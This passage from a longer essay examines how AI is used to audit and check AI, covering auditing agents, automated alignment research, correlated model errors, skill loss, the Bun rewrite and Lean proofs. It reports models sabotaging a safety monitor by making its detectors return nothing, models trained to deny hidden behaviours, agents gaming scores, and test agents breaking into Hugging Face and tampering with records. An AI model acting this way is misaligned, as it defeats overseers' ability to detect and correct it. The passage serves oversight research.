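| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | A person working with the agent | Identified all 3 saboteurs and both sound models |

The rates are not directly comparable, because some flaws were much harder to find than others, but they show that an all-clear from some of these agents would provide little reassurance. The earlier calculation assumed a 10% chance of a serious fault and a 5% false alarm rate. Under those assumptions, an all-clear from an auditor that catches 13% of faults would lower the estimated risk only to about 9.2%. An all-clear from one that catches half would lower it to 5.5%.

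Pooling many runs raised success only from 13% to 42%. About four runs would have been enough for that if they had failed independently and somebody could recognise the right answer whenever it appeared. So either the runs tended to miss the same things, or the right answer was hard to tell from the wrong ones.

AuditBench measures how often the agent finds a behaviour that is present, but every model in it has one, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. An agent with ten guesses might report several behaviours that a sound model doesn't have. Treutlein and colleagues included two sound models, which makes theirs a better test of an auditor's judgement, although five models is a very small sample.

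Their agent's failure is informative because the agent had the evidence. It produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But it lost the evidence for two of the saboteurs when it combined thousands of results into an overall report, because all five models also misbehaved in other, more erratic ways. Given two hours, the human auditor, Sam Bowman, read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores and found clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

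The person and the agent depended on each other, because the agent created the situations that brought out the sabotage and the person noticed what it had found. The agent would have succeeded alone if the experimenters had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which misbehaved much less than the two sound models in the test.

### How far the auditors needed to look inside

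The most successful tools in AuditBench used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran the model under study on them, and gave the agent both the prompts and the answers. These tools did not examine the model's internal activity.

One hidden behaviour was to praise Anthropic researchers enthusiastically while treating everyone else normally. The agent found no sign of this in an ordinary conversation. But when the agent had the model invent user messages, the model wrote one from someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then used such messages in conversations and saw the difference in treatment. Once the agent has found this pattern, a person can confirm it by sending the same question twice and mentioning Anthropic in only one message, much as the clerk could use paired test claims.

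This is evidence against the strongest reading of step 3. The agent ran on Anthropic's software and the models in the main set were versions of Meta's Llama, so the agent did not have to be the same AI as the one it analyzed, or a closely related one.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity had mixed results. The best were activation oracles, the models that answer questions about activations. In one group of models, they improved on the basic agent for 8 of the 14 behaviours and raised its success rate at finding opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. For other behaviours, their answers were often too general or too noisy to help. Sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into recurring patterns that people can often label by topic, helped less.

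Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, and found that good evidence did not always lead to a correct diagnosis. Agents often used an effective tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as a quirk. Even for an AI analyst, then, reading a model's internal activity is still far from replacing an understanding of the model.

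### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted flaws may not be a fair substitute for flaws that arise in ordinary training. Physicists had a similar dispute about using an electrostatic pulse in place of a gravitational wave. AuditBench provides some evidence because it planted each behaviour in more than one way. It trained some models on transcripts of the behaviour and others on invented documents describing it, and the models trained on documents were substantially easier to audit. An auditor's success rate therefore depends on how the flaw was introduced, and may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted.

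The makers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. For models trained on invented documents, the more effective of two methods cut the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%. This retraining removed almost all the value a model's denial had as evidence that it lacked the behaviour. Thomas Reid made the same point about asking a man whether he is honest.

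Real misbehaviour has since escaped this kind of testing. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted limits. These tests will help if the same problem returns, but the need for them also confirms that a good record on known flaws does not establish how common unknown ones are.

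### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Understanding a system includes being able to correct it as well as find what is wrong with it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

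For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the target model for about 30 minutes each time, and read one another's results. A separate program scored every method on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

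closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 had closed 0.75 of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

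Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have quickly fixed the problem. The experiment shows that agents can try many more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers, but it does not rule out that people could have found equally good methods.

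In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both kinds of run began with the same survey of mostly human research, so the result does not show that the agents no longer needed people. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help.

#### Who checked the agents' work

Claude models did much of the checking. Claude Opus 4.8, which had proposed the methods, also read the code before each run and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. In another test with Petri, a program that invents situations to provoke misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge. The reviewers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. If Claude Opus 4.8 tends to overlook some kind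 of cheating, the true figure could be higher.

Other checks did not depend on Claude. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark, and some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. These checks are a reasonable answer to step 4, but they relied on people having already defined and measured the failures, and the agents needed a benchmark to have something to improve.

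A method could also pass the check even if it had reduced the model's abilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test had so few questions that drops of this size were within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

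In an early study, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. An institution that had lost its best model might therefore get useful work from an older one. But both models came from the same company, and the result covers only the ten failures that the researchers chose to measure.

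Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it might work, and a second monitor checked the paper against the code. A fix with a written explanation is better than an unexplained one, but the experiment measured how well the fixes worked, not how well people understood them. The methods also became more complex as a run went on. An explaining model may also mislead people, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can look compelling while containing critical errors that both people and AI agents miss.

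### Whether another developer's model is an independent check

An institution that distrusts one company's AI could ask another company's to check it. How much this helps depends on how far the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a statistic they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

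CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time. They would both be wrong 4% of the time and pick the same wrong option in a quarter of those cases, or 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

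The correction for expected agreement matters because accurate models often agree just because they are both right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. But the Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

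The trend is also unfavourable, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with those from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity, and an initial look at models with a different internal design suggested that changing the design might not be enough to prevent it.

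*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes correlated errors in AI forecasting too.

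Adding more models does not remove the errors that all of them make. As Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out in a study of 67 models, any method that selects one model's answer is limited by how often every model is wrong at once. If that rate is β,

highest possible accuracy = 1 − β

If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three would be wrong on one question in a thousand. But if all three fail on the same 6% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can exceed 94% accuracy.

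Another company's model is still worth consulting because its errors only partly overlap with the first model's. Goel and colleagues also found that when a weaker model labelled training examples for a stronger one, the stronger model gained more on tasks where their errors differed more. But the evidence doesn't support treating a second developer's model as an independent check by default, and that assumption is weakest for the best models.

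Most of this evidence comes from tests with an answer key, mainly multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues say they lacked a reliable way to measure similarity between free-text answers. Two models might agree more, or less, when they explain an agency's rules than when they answer exam questions. The minister could test this at her own agency by giving both models cases her clerk had already decided by hand and counting how often both made the same mistake.

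### What people know after the AI is gone

An AI's explanation might still leave people with an understanding of their own, which they can use after somebody switches the AI off.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something close to this with 52 software developers. They all knew Python and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

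According to Anthropic, the developers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly faster. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when they have to correct a system without help.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI into six groups:

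| How they used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked conceptual questions | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left the coding to it | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Came to rely on it more as they went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Used it repeatedly to debug their code | 31 minutes | 24% |

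Some of these people evidently learned a lot while using AI and retained it without the AI, at least for a few minutes. The most successful group did better than the average developer who had worked alone. But only about 26 people had the assistant, so each group was tiny. They also chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The comparison between people with and without AI is much more reliable, because Shen and Tamkin assigned them at random.

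Shen and Tamkin summarise earlier studies in which the improvements people made with AI tended to disappear when they no longer had it. Wu and colleagues found that AI help improved people's results on tasks such as writing a performance review, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues studied consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. They compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants' new abilities lasted only while they had access to it.

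These were all short exercises, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to people who work with AI for years. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data cannot settle this. Records of AI use show what people accomplish with it but not whether they get better at working alone. Controlled studies test independent ability, but in narrow settings, and their results depend heavily on how the AI helps. Fan proposes following people who agree to share their usage records, varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and testing them separately without it. She considers this important partly because societies have historically recovered from technological change by training people in new skills.

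Shen and Tamkin also had an advantage that the minister lacks. They knew the correct answers to their quiz because people had designed Trio and written its documentation. None of these studies tests whether people who used an AI to understand an opaque system can run or correct that system once the AI is taken away.

The benefits agency would be a suitable place to try it. Researchers could copy the agency's system, plant a misreading of the shared-housing rule, and give the copy to two groups of caseworkers. One group would spend a month studying the copy with an AI explainer, and the other with paper files and the old analysis tool. A week after the researchers withdrew the explainer, both groups would predict the system's decisions on fifty new claims, look for the planted error and try to correct it. The researchers would then check the corrections against claims that a court had already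 decided.

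## How laboratories and software teams use AI to check AI

AI companies and software teams now use AI to check AI in their everyday work, often under a deadline and without known correct answers to compare against. Several of them published accounts in 2026 that are detailed enough to show what people could still have checked if they had lost access to the AI.

### A model that repaired its own tests

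Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously. This takes a lot of software to set tasks, record answers and calculate scores, and the software often breaks. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively through Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to debug this software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure".

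Anthropic acknowledged that a model with aims its developers did not intend could influence the tools that measure it, and that busy teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous aims, and because it had found no evidence of any in this one. The second reason is weaker because the model had presumably helped repair software that processed some of the evidence. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it.

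The criticism applies only to results that depend on those tools. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Opus 4.6 on its own private set of reasoning puzzles, and two other outside organisations ran tests of professional and financial work. Anthropic also asked 16 of its staff whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, given current or near-future supporting software. None thought it could, though some believed sufficiently powerful software would make this possible. Anthropic would still have had all this evidence if it had lost Claude halfway through the testing. But the evidence is about the model's abilities and provides little information about its aims, and the company's judgement of the risk depended on those aims.

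*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the same forum, goes further and describes most of the card as Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That description seems too strong for the results on abilities, which include the outside tests and multiple-choice exams with fixed answers.

A team in this position can check its repaired software by running it on an older model whose scores people recorded before the repair. If the scores change, someone has to explain why. The test resembles sending a known pulse into a gravitational-wave detector. It doesn't need the new model's help, but it would miss a change that affected only the new model's scores. Anthropic wrote that it was developing mitigations but did not describe a fallback in which staff would do the work without the model.

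By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Claude's rating of its own share

Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much of its research they do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company noted that its own models had made the ratings behind this estimate.

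A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate this figure, but the low February figure limits by how much. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led would have reported about 5% in February even if Claude had led nothing. So false credit can explain very little of the 26% if the same rater applied the same standard in both months. A newer rater or a change in the kind of work would weaken this reasoning. People could check the figure by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves without seeing Claude's ratings. A sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true share.

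### Reading 70,000 messages in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how they reviewed the material.

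Besides the messages, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or 37 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

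The investigators depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the incident and had taken part in the same misconduct. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI shut off that model after the incident, even to its own researchers, so the investigators had to study it without being able to query it.

The analysis agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated the relevant passages from 1 to 5, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. The agents had picked out most of those parts, and the researchers chose some at random. The researchers had no time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches.

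METR caught some errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed a form of record tampering that later work found at least 96 times. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. METR expects that other errors remain and cannot rule out that the model lied. METR also believes that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

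The researchers could test some of the agents' work against known facts. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the agents wrote software that estimated it from clues such as clock readings. The researchers tested this software by hiding each known time in turn and comparing it with the estimate. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were close to them.

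In another test, the researchers had an agent look for the transcript in which each of 100 randomly chosen messages originated. They had only about 285 transcripts at that stage, and the agent could not trace most of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. Further analysis of those transcripts could not have supplied the rest. OpenAI then provided around 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, and with the full set the agent found a likely author for 99 out of 100 messages.

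METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. With more time, people could have done a reduced version. About 63,000 of the items were plain messages, and at 30 seconds each, three people could have read them all in a little over four weeks. Understanding the messages would have taken longer, because many made little sense without the surrounding transcripts. People could then have read a random sample of transcripts, though they would probably have missed rare events. Without AI, people could still have understood the incident, but later and less completely.

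### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days with one engineer supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The change added about a million lines, and he would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night, to read them all in 11 days.

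As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewers could catch random slips, but they might have had the same blind spots as the writer because they were the same model.

Two other checks did not share this weakness. The Rust compiler rejects many errors in how a program uses memory, which was Sumner's main reason for choosing Rust. Bun also already had a large set of tests written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, the set had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The new version passed them all on every platform before Sumner accepted it, and he confirmed that the tests had run. He says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

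Each test gives the program a task and compares the result with the expected one. Passing the tests is strong evidence that the new version of Bun behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. It does not show that the old behaviour was correct, and the last Zig version had 128 bugs that the new version fixes.

Passing tests also doesn't show how a program behaves in situations the tests don't cover. Sumner lists 19 known faults introduced by Claude's translation of Bun into Rust, all since fixed. In one, Claude left a temporary number in place of a limit, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did. In another, a line that looked almost identical in both languages worked differently. Rust leaves certain debugging checks out of the version that users receive, and one of those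 checks contained a step that Bun needed, so the program failed for some users even though it worked for developers.

The tests also don't show whether anybody understands the new code. Sumner argues that the Rust follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understands one understands the other. He read much of the code side by side with the original and checked that Claude's reviewers were catching the differences. His claim is plausible for such a literal translation, but most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages and meant different things. Someone relying on knowledge of the Zig version would have wrongly predicted what the Rust did there.

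If Claude became unavailable tomorrow, Bun's developers would be in a good position. They know the original program and still have its last Zig release, and the tests and the compiler work without AI. Their position could get worse with time, because they plan to gradually rewrite the code in a more typical Rust style. As they do, it will resemble the original program less, so they will need to learn the new code as they go.

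This matters particularly to Anthropic because Claude Code now runs on the Rust version of Bun. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code. Claude Code therefore depends on a program that Claude rewrote using Claude Code, an operational loop much like that of a self-hosting compiler. The last Zig release of Bun is an obvious seed for recovery.

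### How a small program can check a long proof

Even 1.4 million comparisons cover only some of what a program might do, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

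OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

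Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and Lean relies on this. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but if a stranger suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check them by multiplying, without knowing how he found them or whether he is honest.

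Lean does something similar for proofs:

1. The author writes the theorem as an exact formal statement.
2. The author supplies a proof, and Lean expands it into a complete series of elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules of logic and that the steps together prove the statement.

A false step should fail when it reaches the kernel, even if the author is careless or dishonest or other parts of Lean contain bugs. People need to trust only the kernel, the computer that runs it, and the basic assumptions of the logic. The kernel is far larger than the 357-byte seed that compiler builders used, but specialists can read it, and programmers have written separate checkers to compare with it. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof, so readers can see whether the author has added the conclusion as one of them.

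This makes it much less important who wrote the proof. OpenAI published an earlier set of results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then wrote the Lean versions. The kernel checked the proofs, and there is no reason to expect it to share the model's mistakes, whereas the model's approval of its own arguments would have been weak evidence that they were correct.

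The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose that someone wants to prove that there is no largest prime number. The correct statement is that for every number n there is a number p such that

p > n **and** p is prime

Now suppose that the author writes "or" by mistake:

p > n **or** p is prime

This is trivially true, because p = n + 1 always satisfies the first half. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of it, and a careless reader might announce a verified proof about primes. Real mistakes are harder to spot. They may lie in a definition many pages away, or in one of Lean's conventions, such as the rule that 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers. If the same AI writes the informal claim, the formal statement and the proof, it may repeat the same misreading in all three. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions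 it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

The other 58% of OpenAI's main results had no such check. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes translating a major result into formal language as essentially a separate project from finding it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area of number theory, that seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one was verified in Lean.

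### Correct proofs that people struggle to follow

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mathematicians then tried to follow the argument in the paper.

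A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. Readers therefore had a computer-checked proof and a readable explanation, but the check did not apply to the explanation. An institution that receives a verified decision and a fluent explanation of it could be in the same position.

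Some of the October manuscripts explained hardly anything. A senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to his colleague in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The quality varied, however. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the texts AI rubbish and reports that, according to another, the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

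Mathematicians would still have the Lean proofs if OpenAI switched the model off. They could rerun the kernel on an ordinary computer in twenty years and get the same answer. They could also study the proofs, which include every step, although the steps may be too small and numerous to reveal the main idea. For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, they would have to find the errors themselves. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the results.

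### Verifying a result and understanding it

Verifying a result means establishing that it meets a stated condition, which people can do without understanding the result. A mathematician, for example, may know for certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. People can also understand much of a result without having verified it. Sumner understood much of Bun's new code, but neither he nor the tests had caught a wrong limit in it.

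A mathematician can safely use a verified theorem in her own work without following its proof, and often that is all she needs. But if she needs a slightly different theorem, such as the same one with a weaker assumption, she has to understand the proof to adapt it herself. The proof assistant's kernel will reject a failed attempt, but it won't show which idea in the proof needed the assumption or what might replace it.

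The same method could help a benefits agency if the law on entitlement were written in a formal language and the AI had to attach to each decision a proof that it followed from the law and the claimant's file. A small checking program could then block every decision without a valid proof. The minister would not need to trust the AI or know how it worked, and the program would check every claim, whereas her clerk can examine only a sample. Where people have written down the conditions for a correct decision, this is a strong answer to step 4 of the argument, the claim that nothing an AI produces can count as independent evidence.

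People would still have to check that the formal law said what parliament intended and that the facts in the file were true. The minister's agency has no such standard, and checking its decisions against the AI's rules would show only that the AI had followed them. Her officials would have to decide and write down what they wanted the rules to achieve, which requires more knowledge of housing, families and money than of AI.

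None of these accounts describes a laboratory or regulator that keeps a way of doing this work without AI, or that has practised doing so, as internet companies practise for disasters. Bun's tests and the Lean kernel run without AI, but evaluating new models and investigating incidents depend much more on it. Nobody has published a measurement of how long people would need to do either task by hand, or how much they would miss.
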